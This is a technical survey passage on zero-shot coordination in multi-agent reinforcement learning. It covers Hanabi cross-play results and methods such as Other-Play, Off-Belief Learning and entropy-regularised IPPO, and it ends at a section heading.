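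Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, sorted plays by the preceding hint and what the player already knew about the card. They studied agents trained with off-belief learning, a method that limits what an agent can read into its partner's past moves. Blocking a single convention lowered the score only slightly, because some of the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several together lowered it by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77. A partner from another training run is likely to disrupt many conventions at once, so the damage may be greater than any single recorded clash suggests. The comparison is imperfect because a blocked agent loses a signal, while a mismatched agent acts on a wrong reading of one.

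### Independent PPO in Hanabi

The SAD results do not by themselves show that IPPO fails, because IPPO learns in a different way. In self-play the two are close. Yu and colleagues trained IPPO for up to ten billion steps with at least three seeds, and compared it with published results for SAD and for value decomposition networks (VDN), which learn the team's value as a sum of one value per agent. The table gives average self-play scores:

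| Players | IPPO | SAD | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.00 | 23.87 | 23.83 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.69 | 23.71 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.27 | 23.03 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 22.06 | 21.28 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that IPPO falls behind in larger teams because its critic lacks information about the whole game. *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library with its own versions of Hanabi and IPPO, reproduces the two-player result, reporting an average score of 23.95.

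The way Yu and colleagues assign rewards helps explain how IPPO learns a hint convention. A hint scores nothing by itself, so they credit each turn with everything the team earns before the same player's next turn. If Alice gives a hint and Bob responds by playing a card successfully, the point counts towards both her hint and his play. When this result is better than their critics predicted, PPO makes Alice more likely to give that hint and Bob more likely to respond with that play. Alice's hint then becomes a more reliable sign that the play will succeed, and the convention reinforces itself as in the road game. The update does not depend on whether the hint's literal content justified the play.

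Muglich and colleagues measured IPPO's cross-play between seeds, as a baseline for their own method. Their population had five teams. For each team they ran the training five times and kept the policy with the highest return. The results were:

- self-play: 24.04
- mean cross-play: 4.02
- median cross-play: 0.12

The failure was uneven. The median cross-play score was 0.12, so the upper half of the results must have averaged about 8 to bring the mean up to 4.02. Some teams had therefore learned partly compatible conventions. Under strict scoring, a near-zero average means that a pairing loses all three lives in nearly every game. If teams had kept the points from cards already on the stacks, the gap would have been smaller, though probably still large. The paper gives a standard error of 0.17 for the mean, but with only five teams, the mean for another population could differ by much more.

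The paper used ordinary PPO settings for Hanabi. Each round of training used 1,024 parallel games of 128 steps and made four passes over each sample, with a clipping range ε of 0.2, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. The learning rate started at 0.00001 and fell steadily. The listed settings omit the entropy coefficient α, but Forkel and colleagues later brought IPPO's cross-play score close to its self-play score with α = 0.05. The figure of 4.02 therefore applies to this baseline, not to IPPO at every setting.

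Muglich and colleagues also tried to repair the finished policies by averaging each one over all 120 ways of relabelling the colours, so that it no longer favoured any colour. The median cross-play score of the IPPO teams rose only from 0.12 to 0.14. Averaging replaces a team's preferred colour code with a blend of many codes, and it does not change conventions that don't depend on colour, such as which position in the hand a rank hint refers to.

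### What the two failures have in common

SAD and IPPO differ in most of their design, yet both reached about 24 points in self-play and lost at least 20 of them in cross-play. Both train a team to score well with its own members, and many incompatible conventions serve that purpose equally well. Forkel and colleagues likewise attribute the failures of IPPO and independent deep Q-learning, which is a value-learning method like SAD, to the lack of any constraint on which convention the algorithms converge to. Clipping cannot be the general cause, since SAD does not use it, and neither can the extra information that SAD gives agents about their partners' intended moves, since IPPO does without it.

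The two scores should not be used to rank the methods, because Hu and colleagues varied both the network design and the seed, while Muglich and colleagues varied only the seed and kept the best of five runs for each team. It is unclear how much these choices matter. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026) compared 11 versions of one training method that differed in network design, λ and other details. Pairs from different versions averaged 4.85 and pairs from the same version 4.89, so the extra variation made almost no difference. But they tested only Other-Play, a method designed to make separately trained agents compatible, and only in the game Yōkai, so ordinary self-play in Hanabi might be more sensitive to such variation.

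A shared objective allows many conventions, and the details of training can make some of them more likely than others. A small addition to SAD shows how large this effect can be.

### Why predicting playable cards helped

Hu and colleagues trained another 12 models with a variant called SAD+AUX, whose network also predicts whether a card in the agent's own hand is playable, can be discarded or is of unknown status. SAD's developers had added this auxiliary task specifically for Hanabi. The agents still trained only with their own teammates, but their average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 17.65, while their self-play score rose only slightly, from 23.97 to 24.09.

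The researchers attribute this result to the task, which they say encourages agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions. Whether a card is playable depends on the card and the stacks, so the right answer is the same in every training run, while the meaning agents learn to give a hint of the fifth colour varies between runs. A network that has to track the status of its cards can use the same information to choose an action. If the literal content of the hints makes it confident that a card is playable, it can play that card safely with any partner, because hints are always true.

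This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. The auxiliary task also allows private codes, because it rewards any reading that predicts the card's status, grounded or not. For example, if a teammate hints the fifth colour only when the agent's first card is useless, the network can learn to predict "discardable" from that hint. The task probably still makes grounded readings easier to learn, since they are correct from the first game, whereas a code helps only after the teammate has begun to use it.

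Judging by the scores, the task seems to have made clashes rarer without eliminating them. The average cross-play score was 21.09 without the worst of the 12 models. This and the average for all 12 imply that the worst model scored only about half a point with the other eleven, which played well with one another. Adding Other-Play, which deals with the colour symmetry directly, to SAD+AUX raised the average further.

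Agents can also reach a high cross-play score even though their conventions conflict. In a side experiment, Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents, and each agent practised with every member of its own population. The agents scored about 23.5 within their population and about 20 across the two. These populations differed less in their settings than the 12 models did, so their scores are not directly comparable with those models' scores. The response matrices showed that the two populations used colour hints very differently. This conflict had little effect on their scores because the agents seldom gave colour hints. The researchers judged that people would find these agents hard to play with.

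## Other-Play and the zero-shot coordination problem

In 2020, Hu and colleagues set the goal of making agents from separate training runs compatible, rather than maximizing each team's own score. They called this problem zero-shot coordination and proposed a training method for it, Other-Play.

### Agreeing only on a learning rule

Zero-shot coordination (ZSC) is the problem of finding a method for training agents independently so that they play well together the first time they meet. Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule several AI designers should agree on if their agents must work together in games the designers don't yet know, and the designers can't consult each other once they know the game. A learning rule here is a function that takes any cooperative game and returns a joint policy. The paper's example is self-driving cars from different firms, which meet each other in new traffic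 situations every day.

Once the game is known, each designer separately trains a whole team and keeps one member. The kept agents then play one episode together with fixed policies, and their cross-play score is the rule's score. The designers share no labels for the game's states, actions and observations. In the lever game, each may number the levers differently, so they cannot agree to pull "the third lever", but they can agree to pull a lever whose reward differs from all the others because each designer can identify it from the game itself.

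ZSC resembles an older problem, ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins a team of strangers. They may be any kind of agent, including self-play agents with private codes, and the newcomer usually learns about them while playing. In ZSC, every partner is trained with the same learning rule, and no agent updates its policy after training. The two problems can have opposite answers. In the lever game, pulling a lever at random suits self-play partners but is a poor rule for ZSC, where both agents can pick the 0.9 lever.

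### Symmetries and the Other-Play objective

A designer without labels cannot tell a convention from its relabelled copies. In full, Hu and colleagues define a symmetry as a set φ of one-to-one maps of the states, the actions and the observations that satisfies three conditions for every agent *i*:

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a)$$

$$O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s), \phi(a), i) = O(o \mid s, a, i)$$

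$$R(\phi(s'), \phi(a), \phi(s)) = R(s', a, s)$$

A symmetry must preserve the game's state changes, observations and rewards. Forkel and colleagues add that it must also preserve the probability of each starting state. For example, if a robot is in a square room with its goal in the middle, mirroring the room from left to right is a symmetry as long as "move left" and "move right" also swap names. If the goal were against the left wall, mirroring would move it to the right wall, which would make a different game.

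A symmetry also turns one policy into another. The new policy φ(π) does in the renamed situation what π did in the original one:

$$\phi(\pi)(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi(a \mid \tau)$$

Self-play maximises the return $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ of two agents that trained together. Other-Play maximises the average return when a random symmetry renames the partner's policy:

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

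Φ is the set of all the game's symmetries, each equally likely. In the road game, Φ contains only "change nothing" and "swap left and right". A team that always keeps left meets a left-keeping partner half the time and a right-keeping partner the other half, so its Other-Play value is 0.5, although its self-play score is 1.

Hu and colleagues argue that two designers can do no better than the Other-Play objective. Without labels, a learning rule must return every relabelled copy of a policy equally often. If both designers use the same rule, they draw their copies independently, so their expected cross-play score equals the policy's Other-Play value. The best rule therefore picks the policy with the highest such value, and neither designer gains by switching to another rule alone. However, more than one policy may have the highest value, a gap in the argument that came to light a year later.

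### Training with private labels

At the start of each episode, Other-Play draws a random symmetry for each agent separately. It uses that symmetry to relabel everything the agent observes, and translates the agent's chosen action back before carrying it out in the game. An existing learning algorithm, such as SAD or PPO, then trains on these episodes without modification.

In Hanabi the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. When Alice hints "red", Bob may receive "blue" in one game and "green" in the next. If Alice uses red as a code for "discard your first card", Bob sees the code under a different colour each time and cannot learn it. He can still use the hint's literal content, because he learns which of his cards share a colour.

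The lever game shows how the objective reverses the ranking of policies. Renaming can turn each of the nine 1.0 levers into any other, but it always leaves the 0.9 lever in place. Suppose both agents pull the 0.9 lever with probability *x* and one of the others with probability 1 − *x*. The Other-Play value is

$$J_{OP} = 0.9x^2 + \frac{(1-x)^2}{9}$$

because two agents who both choose a 1.0 lever now match only one time in nine. The value is 0.11 at *x* = 0 and 0.9 at *x* = 1. Hu and colleagues trained agents on this objective with 30 seeds, and the agents settled on the 0.9 lever and earned 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs.

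A good objective doesn't guarantee that a particular learner will find its maximum. The formula's lowest point is at *x* ≈ 0.11, slightly above the 0.1 that an agent starts with if it favours no lever. Two independent learners that follow the exact gradient from 0.1 move away from the 0.9 lever and end up choosing at random among the other nine. The agents in the experiment probably avoided this because they used joint action learning, which evaluates both players' choices together.

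### What Other-Play changed in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD and to SAD+AUX, the variant that also predicts whether cards are playable, and again trained 12 models of each kind. The last column leaves out the worst model of the twelve:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
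| SAD+AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD+AUX + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play barely lowered self-play scores and raised plain SAD's cross-play score by nearly 13 points. But it did not make all runs compatible. The averages imply that the worst SAD + Other-Play model scored only about half a point with the other eleven. When the auxiliary task was added, even the worst model averaged about 20.

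The remaining clashes came from conventions that treat all colours alike, so private colour labels can neither disrupt them nor turn one into another. The most compatible SAD + Other-Play agent used colour hints mostly to mark a card worth saving or, combined with a later rank hint, to narrow down what a card could be. Its worst partner used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

Network size also affected how well agents trained from different seeds cooperated. The smallest networks, with one ordinary layer and no shortcut around the memory layers, cooperated almost perfectly. Larger networks learned more varied strategies and scored lower when paired with each other. This fits the idea that Other-Play removes one family of conventions, while the details of training determine which of the remaining conventions agents learn.

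### Several best policies

Treutlein and colleagues found the gap in the optimality argument by formalizing the no-labels assumption. In their label-free coordination game, each designer receives a copy of the true game with randomly renamed states, actions, observations and players, and trains a joint policy on that copy. The policies are then translated back into the true game, where one agent from each designer plays. Their definition of a symmetry is also broader than the original because it can rename actions differently for each player and swap the players themselves.

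They then give a game in which Other-Play has two incompatible solutions. Two players each choose between two levers, over two rounds. They earn 1 point for a match and lose 1 for a mismatch, and after the first round each sees what the other chose. In the first round they can only pick at random. If they mismatch, they must pick at random again, since nothing determines which player should switch. If they match, the lever they chose gives them a shared reference point, and they can either both repeat it or both switch to the other one.

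Either plan earns an average of 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, and both maximise the Other-Play objective. When a repeater plays with a switcher, they lose a point whenever they matched in round one, so they average −0.5. In a population split evenly between the two plans, average cross-play is 0. Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 recurrent networks on such games, and in the two-round game Other-Play learned repeating and switching equally well. They suggest that the same problem, rather than poor optimisation, may explain the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play for SAD with Other-Play in Hanabi.

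Their fix is Other-Play with tie-breaking. Each designer trains several policies, up to 32 in the experiments, computes a number for each, and keeps the policy with the highest number. To compute it, the program rewrites the histories of play so that they no longer depend on labels, feeds them to a neural network with fixed random weights that are the same for every designer, and averages the outputs. With 32 policies to choose from, cross-play scores came close to the best possible value. The paper proves that the method, in its ideal form, is optimal for the label-free problem.

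Treutlein and colleagues took this as a reason to reject the formal problem. Designers who share the random weights of a tie-breaking network have still agreed on an arbitrary convention, one that applies to every game. Some tie-breaks seem natural, such as preferring to repeat a lever that has worked, but in other games no tie-break does. Treutlein and colleagues describe a variant in which only one player has an extra task in the last round, which makes the two players distinguishable. Under the best Other-Play policies, one designated player then switches levers after a mismatch, but the choice of player looks arbitrary. It would be more sensible for strangers to both pick at random again, but that plan scores lower under the formal objective, so no learning algorithm that is optimal for the formal problem can learn it.

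They therefore proposed a looser form of ZSC, in which designers may share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not seeds, parameters or code. The term "high-level idea" remains vague. The Yōkai experiment by Wolski and colleagues gives this form some support, because different versions of Other-Play cooperated with each other as well as identical ones did. However, Wolski and colleagues started with 22 versions and discarded the 11 that played poorly even in self-play. Designers who share only an idea would also need to recognise and drop failed attempts, though each can do this alone.

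Even the looser version lets every designer train on an exact copy of the game. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) argue that this is unrealistic outside board games and simulators. Their example is a group of earthquake rescue robots from different manufacturers, each with slightly different sensors and a slightly different model of the site. In their version, each designer sees a distorted copy of the game, and the designers share only the knowledge of how likely each game and each distortion is. They show that this reduces to ordinary ZSC in a larger game, where the true game is part of the hidden state and each agent's distorted copy is part of its private observation. Designers can then use IPPO with Other-Play on the larger game without changing the algorithm.

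### Learning the symmetries

Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. In Hanabi a person can write it down, but finding the symmetries of a large game automatically can be computationally infeasible. Muglich and colleagues dealt with both this problem and the conventions that colour symmetries miss by changing what counts as a symmetry. An "expected return symmetry" need not leave the game unchanged. It only has to turn every best self-play policy into another best self-play policy. (The definition uses policies that still try every action sometimes, so that a relabelling must also make sense in situations that perfect play never reaches.)

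Ordinary symmetries all meet this condition, and so do some other relabellings. In one small example, two agents earn one point in total by matching on either of two actions, but the two matches lead through different states and give the reward at different times. Swapping the actions changes the game, so it is not an ordinary symmetry. But it turns one best convention into the other, and two separate runs can choose different conventions and clash.

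The wider definition has to allow some relabellings, because Other-Play without any is just self-play. But if it allows every possible relabelling, the partner's policy becomes mostly nonsense, and the agent learns to play with a partner that acts at random. Relabellings that preserve high scores should give the agent partners that differ from it and still play well.

In Hanabi, each simulated designer learned its own symmetries, in these steps:

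1. Train six IPPO teams in ordinary self-play and freeze their weights.
2. Pick 64 random swaps of two actions.
3. For each swap, train a small network to relabel the observations so that the frozen teams still score well.
4. Keep the 11 relabellings that best preserve the score.
5. Train five new teams with Other-Play on those relabellings, and enter the one with the highest return.

The table compares five designers of this kind with five who used plain IPPO and five who used IPPO with all 120 colour symmetries:

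| Method | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| IPPO + Other-Play, colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| IPPO + Other-Play, learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The colour symmetries closed less than a quarter of IPPO's gap, so most of the clashes in these runs probably came from conventions that don't depend on colour. The learned relabellings recovered most of the lost points, even though nobody told the agents which features of the game were interchangeable.

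The method depends heavily on the policies it learns from. In the cooking game OvercookedV2, it raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8 but cut the self-play score from 162 to 28. It also fails on the two-round game with two levers, because no renaming of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch". With three levers the problem disappears, because after a mismatch exactly one lever is unused and both players can move to it.

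### Off-Belief Learning and the cat/dog game

A different approach is to stop agents from reading private meanings into their partners' actions at all. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, introduced this method along with the cat/dog game, in which Alice can signal to Bob for free which pet she sees. The scores below use the payoffs of Forkel and colleagues, who lowered the cost of revealing the pet from 5 points to 3:

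| What Alice does | What Bob does | Team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Guesses, using the same code | 10 |
| Signals | Guesses, using the opposite code | −10 |
| Signals | Bails out | 1 |
| Reveals the pet | Guesses what he sees | 7 |
| Bails out | Nothing | 1 |

Each self-play run settles on one of the two signalling codes, so the average cross-play score is 0 if both codes are equally common. Revealing the pet is grounded, because Bob sees the animal regardless of what he believes about Alice. It scores 7 with any partner who acts sensibly on what he sees.

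Off-Belief Learning starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts completely at random, and trains a new policy π₁. At every step, the agent interprets all past actions as if π₀ had taken them, and expects all future actions to come from π₁. The value of an action *a* after agent *i*'s history $\tau^i$ is then

$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[R(s, a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\right]$$

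The belief $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}$ gives the probability of each full history τ, including the hidden facts, if π₀ had produced what the agent has seen. *V* is the expected return when everyone follows π₁ from the next history τ′ onwards. The agent favours actions with high values, and a temperature setting controls how strongly.

In the cat/dog game, the calculation starts with Bob's best response to a random Alice. She switches the signal on equally often for cats and dogs, so when Bob sees it on, he still gives each animal a probability of 1/2. A guess is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 on average, and bailing out is worth 1, so he bails out. If Alice reveals a cat, Bob can guess correctly however randomly she acted, because he has seen the animal.

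Alice then chooses her move with this Bob as her future partner. Signaling earns 1 because he will bail out, and bailing out herself also earns 1. Revealing the pet earns −3 + 10 = 7, so she reveals it. No signaling convention forms, because a signal means nothing to Bob and Alice therefore has no reason to send one.

Treating the past and future separately is essential. Cognitive hierarchies, an older approach, train an agent as the best reply to a partner who acts at random throughout. An Alice trained this way would expect to lose 2.67 points on average by revealing the pet, because Bob would ignore it, so she would bail out for 1 point. Hu and colleagues ran each method ten times on their version of the game, where revealing costs 5. The first level of Off-Belief Learning earned 5 points, the grounded optimum for that version, in both self-play and cross-play. The first level of the cognitive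 hierarchy bailed out, and its higher levels learned arbitrary codes.

Other-Play also finds the grounded solution here, since swapping "on" and "off" turns one code into the other. But suppose 51% of the pets are cats and switching the signal on reduces the score by 0.1 points. Then no relabelling leaves the game unchanged, so Other-Play becomes ordinary self-play, and a run may settle on either code. Under Off-Belief Learning, guessing "cat" after any signal is worth only 0.2 points, so Bob still bails out and Alice still reveals the pet.

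Hu and colleagues prove that, in turn-based games, the method has a single solution for any given π₀ and temperature. On the last turn, π₀ determines the agent's beliefs and no turns follow, so the value of every action is determined. This in turn determines the action values on the turn before, and so on back to the first turn. They also prove that a random π₀ leads to the best grounded policy as the temperature approaches zero.

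### From grounded play back to conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is too large for this backward calculation, so a neural network learns to predict the player's hidden hand as if all earlier actions had come from π₀. On each turn, the program samples a hand from this network, simulates the chosen action with that hand, and has the partner respond using the current policy. The agent learns from the simulated outcome.

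In the earlier example of the hinted red 3, ordinary training teaches Bob to trust the hint, because he plays the real card and scores. Under Off-Belief Learning, the sampled card can be a 3 of any colour that the visible cards allow, so the play usually fails and Bob learns to wait until he knows more.

The first level scored 20.92 in self-play without any conventions. Players knew both the colour and rank of over 60% of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of another 28%, but inspection showed that these cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

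Repeating the procedure brings conventions back in a controlled way. Level 2 interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them. Since level 1 agents tend to share useful facts, a level 2 agent can infer that a hinted card probably matters. Every run builds this inference on nearly the same foundation, so the runs stay compatible. Hu and colleagues trained five runs per method and also tested them with Rank Bot and Color Bot, the agents that signal playable cards by rank and by colour:

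| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Other-Play does well with Rank Bot because Rank Bot is one of the five Other-Play runs. It scores 4.05 with Color Bot, which shows how much it still relies on a convention about ranks. Level 4 nearly matches Other-Play in self-play and loses only 0.34 points in cross-play, but the method takes a lot of computing time. Forkel and colleagues built a version on IPPO that reached 24.30 in cross-play at level 6, but one seed took more than 240 hours on one GPU, compared with more than 40 for ordinary IPPO.

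The method is weaker when players act at the same time. In a one-round matching game, it reduces to self-play because there are no past actions to reinterpret. Hu and colleagues suggest splitting such a round into two turns and hiding the first move from the second player. In the ten-lever game, the second player then treats the first pull as random, values each 1.0 lever at 0.1 and the 0.9 lever at 0.09, and picks at random among the nine 1.0 levers. The first player does the same, so they earn 0.11 on average, while Other-Play's best policy earns 0.9. Muglich and colleagues report a similar failure in their two-round game with three levers.

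Ignoring a partner's intentions can also be too cautious. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) points out that Off-Belief Learning would discard a convention that two players had established during the game. The paper reports the same trade-off in language models, which do have labels because they read a description of the game. In the original cat/dog game, Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", while its partner GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points that revealing the pet guarantees. When all the models were given the same short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, they consistently revealed the pet. In games where partners could build a convention as they played, the same instruction led them to choose the safe option instead of building one.

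## Independent PPO with a high entropy bonus

Forkel and Foerster (2025) showed in *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi* that ordinary IPPO can produce compatible Hanabi teams. Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning change how agents train because ordinary self-play had seemed unable to do this. Forkel and Foerster's main change was to raise the entropy coefficient α, which weights the bonus for random choices, from the usual 0.01 to 0.05. In revised versions of the paper, Forkel and colleagues added a theorem and tests in more games.

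### The Hanabi experiments

Forkel and Foerster trained two-player teams with three kinds of network. For each kind, they used ten values of α, from 0.01 to 0.10, and four seeds per value, for a total of 120 training runs. The first kind has two LSTM layers, a common type of memory layer. The second replaces these with ordinary layers, so the agent acts only on its latest observation, which includes the partner's last action. In the third, the public–private network, the memory receives only what all players can see, and a separate memoryless branch also receives the partner's cards.

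After training, the researchers tested the greedy version of each policy, which always takes its most probable action. Every team played 5,000 games with every other team that had the same kind of network. Self-play scores averaged above 24 at almost every setting, while cross-play scores rose with α until they nearly matched self-play. Teams trained at different values of α could also play well together if both values were high enough. The memoryless networks did much worse in cross-play and needed a higher α. Forkel and Foerster suggest that agents without a memory have trouble working out what their partner's actions are meant to convey.

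The best value in this search was 0.05. The researchers then trained four new seeds at that value, which guards against picking a setting that had merely been lucky. With the LSTM network, two-player teams scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play at α = 0.01, and 24.48 and 24.45 at α = 0.05. With four players, cross-play rose from 0.31 to 24.10. The table gives self-play and then cross-play scores at the higher values of α:

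| Players | α | IPPO, LSTM | IPPO, public–private | MAPPO, public–private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.49 / 24.46 | 24.49 / 24.47 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.66 / 24.55 | 24.66 / 24.54 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 24.55 / 24.30 | 24.57 / 24.24 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 / 21.27 | 23.73 / 23.59 | 23.66 / 23.21 |

In these cross-play games, every player came from a different training run. The five-player game was the hardest and needed a higher α. Even then, the LSTM teams lost about two points in cross-play, while the public–private teams lost 0.14. MAPPO's central critic made little difference.

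The scores at α = 0.01 are much less certain than those at 0.05. A separate experiment with the same network, α and λ (0.9) gave an average cross-play score of 22.78 instead of 15.45. Four seeds are few, and Wolski and colleagues saw in Yōkai that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, so a small sample can miss a cluster. At α = 0.05 the two experiments agreed, at 24.45 and 24.48. The higher setting clearly works, but the size of the improvement depends on which low-α runs it is compared with.

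That separate experiment is the one in which a low λ, meaning more reliance on the critic, widened the gap at α = 0.05. It also covered two other values of α. These are the average cross-play scores for two players:

| λ | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.58 | 7.94 | 22.13 |
| 0.80 | 14.36 | 16.18 | 24.32 |
| 0.90 | 22.78 | 24.48 | 24.13 |
| 0.95 | 22.59 | 24.23 | 14.99 |
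| 1.00 | 23.14 | 14.96 | 10.07 |

An α of 0.10 made up for much of the damage at low λ but was too large at high λ. In the three cells at or below 15, self-play fell along with cross-play, so the gap closed but the teams played badly. Tuning α therefore requires tracking both the gap and the score, and the best value may not carry over to another λ.

The previous best cross-play scores were 24.30 with two players, from a successor to Off-Belief Learning, and 23.02 with three, from Off-Belief Learning. IPPO with the LSTM network beat both, and its training runs are far shorter. That comparison of training time excludes the search for α, which a designer would have to repeat in a new game. But the designer can do the search alone, by training a few teams at each value and pairing them with each other.

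### How entropy removes a convention

The road game, in which two drivers earn 1 point for choosing the same side, shows what the bonus does. As before, agent 1 chooses the first action with probability *p* and logit *x*, and agent 2 with probability *q* and logit *y*. With the entropy bonus, the gradient on agent 1's logit becomes

$$p(1-p)\left[(2q-1) - \alpha x\right]$$

The new term, −α*x*, pulls the logit back toward zero, where both actions are equally likely, and pulls harder the further the logit is from zero.

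Since 2*q* − 1 equals tanh(*y*/2), learning stops where α*x* = tanh(*y*/2) and α*y* = tanh(*x*/2). Both equations can hold only if the two logits are equal. Calling their common value θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\tanh(\theta/2)}{\alpha}$$

One solution is always θ = 0, the pair of coin-tossers. Whether there are others depends on the slope of the right-hand side at zero, which is 1/(2α). When α is above 1/2, this slope is below 1 and the curve meets the line only at zero. When α is below 1/2, the curve is steeper than the line at zero and crosses it once more on each side. At α = 0.4 these crossings are at θ ≈ ±1.78, so either each driver keeps left with probability 0.86 or each does so with probability 0.14. The pair of coin-tossers is then unstable, so if both drivers slightly favor the same side, that preference grows until they reach one of these two conventions.

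| α | Probability of the favoured side | Self-play with sampled actions | Self-play, greedy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 1 |
| above 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Average cross-play is 0.5 in every row. If the agents sample their actions at test time, the SP–XP gap shrinks smoothly from 0.49 to 0.14 as α rises from 0.2 to 0.45. If they act greedily, the gap stays at 0.5 right up to the threshold, which shows that the runs are still just as divided between left and right. A small gap between sampled policies may therefore mean only that both teams play noisily.

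The threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a match earns *R* points instead of 1, conventions disappear above α = *R*/2. An α of 0.05 chosen for Hanabi, where each card earns one point, therefore won't have the same effect in a game with rewards of ±10.

In the road game, raising α closes the gap only by lowering the self-play score to 0.5. In Hanabi, it barely lowers scores. Agents trained at α = 0.05 scored 24.45 with new partners, only 0.06 less than agents trained at α = 0.01 scored with their own partners. Forkel and Foerster expect the method to work well in games like this, where the best symmetric policy earns nearly as much as the best private convention.

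Random partners also make private codes harder to learn. Cui and colleagues described this effect in 2021 for a method that trains each agent against a changing set of snapshots of a lower-level agent. The mixture of snapshots is more random than the finished lower-level agent, so its actions reveal less about the hidden cards. When a network predicted the hidden cards from the play so far, its average cross-entropy error was 1.58 for the finished agent and 1.70 for the mixture. An agent that can infer less from its partner's choices has to rely more on what the rules guarantee. The same reasoning probably applies to IPPO, where the entropy bonus keeps the partner's choices random during training.

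### The theorem for exact gradients

Forkel and colleagues prove that something similar happens in every finite Dec-POMDP. Their theorem assumes a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate logit for each action after each possible history, instead of a neural network. It also assumes that the logits follow the exact gradient continuously, with no sampling error and no finite steps. Under these conditions, every game has a finite threshold for α. When α is above this threshold, learning can stop at only one policy. That policy is symmetric, and learning reaches it from any starting point.

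The proof starts from how fast a logit changes. For an action *a* of one agent after a given history, the rate is proportional to

$$\pi(a)\left[Q(a) - \alpha\theta(a) - \sum_b \pi(b)\big(Q(b) - \alpha\theta(b)\big)\right]$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the action's value, meaning the reward the team can expect after it if everyone follows the current policies. The argument then has three parts:

1. Action values are bounded, because the rewards and the length of the game are finite, but the pull −αθ(*a*) grows with the logit. Very large logits therefore shrink, and all of them end up in a region around zero whose width is proportional to 1/α.
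2. At zero the policy is completely random and its entropy is at its maximum. Close to that point, a large enough α makes the entropy term outweigh anything the reward can do, so there is a single resting point, and it attracts every policy in the region.
3. Relabelling the game by one of its symmetries turns a resting point into another resting point. Since there is only one, the relabelling must leave it unchanged, so the policy is symmetric.

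An earlier version of the theorem also covered stochastic steps, in which the learner estimates the gradient from samples, but an erratum withdrew that claim. IPPO always learns from samples, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also does not cover IPPO's use of clipping, an imperfect critic and a neural network that shares its weights across histories.

The proof also does not explain why α = 0.05 is enough in Hanabi. With 20 actions and action values between −1 and 1, the first part of the proof shows only that the logits lie within about 760 of zero at this α, which allows practically any policy. The proof guarantees that some α works in each game, but that α may be so large that the agents act almost at random. The Hanabi result is experimental and uses a much smaller α.

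### Why the maximum-entropy objective has no such guarantee

The effect of entropy depends on how it enters training. PPO's entropy bonus makes an agent more random in the situations that occur, but it gives earlier actions no credit for leading to situations where the agents can be random. Another common approach, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, adds entropy to the reward, so agents also try to reach situations with many open choices. This can give them a new reason to coordinate. Forkel and colleagues point out that the two gradients differ, and they give a counterexample showing that the theorem fails for the maximum-entropy version.

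A small extension of the road game shows how this can happen. Suppose drivers who match go on to a second round, in which each picks one of three actions that don't affect the reward, while drivers who mismatch stop after the first round. In the second round both drivers pick at random, so each has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10. Under the maximum-entropy objective, a match is therefore worth the original point plus 2.20α.

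Conventions disappear only if α exceeds half the value of a match, and that half is now 0.5 + 1.10α. No α is large enough, because raising α increases the value of matching faster than the pressure to be random. Even as α goes to infinity, both drivers choose their favoured side with probability 3/4, and the greedy version of the policy always chooses it, which makes it a full convention. Under PPO's bonus, the second round adds nothing to the value of a match, so the threshold stays at 0.5.

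### What the greedy version recovers
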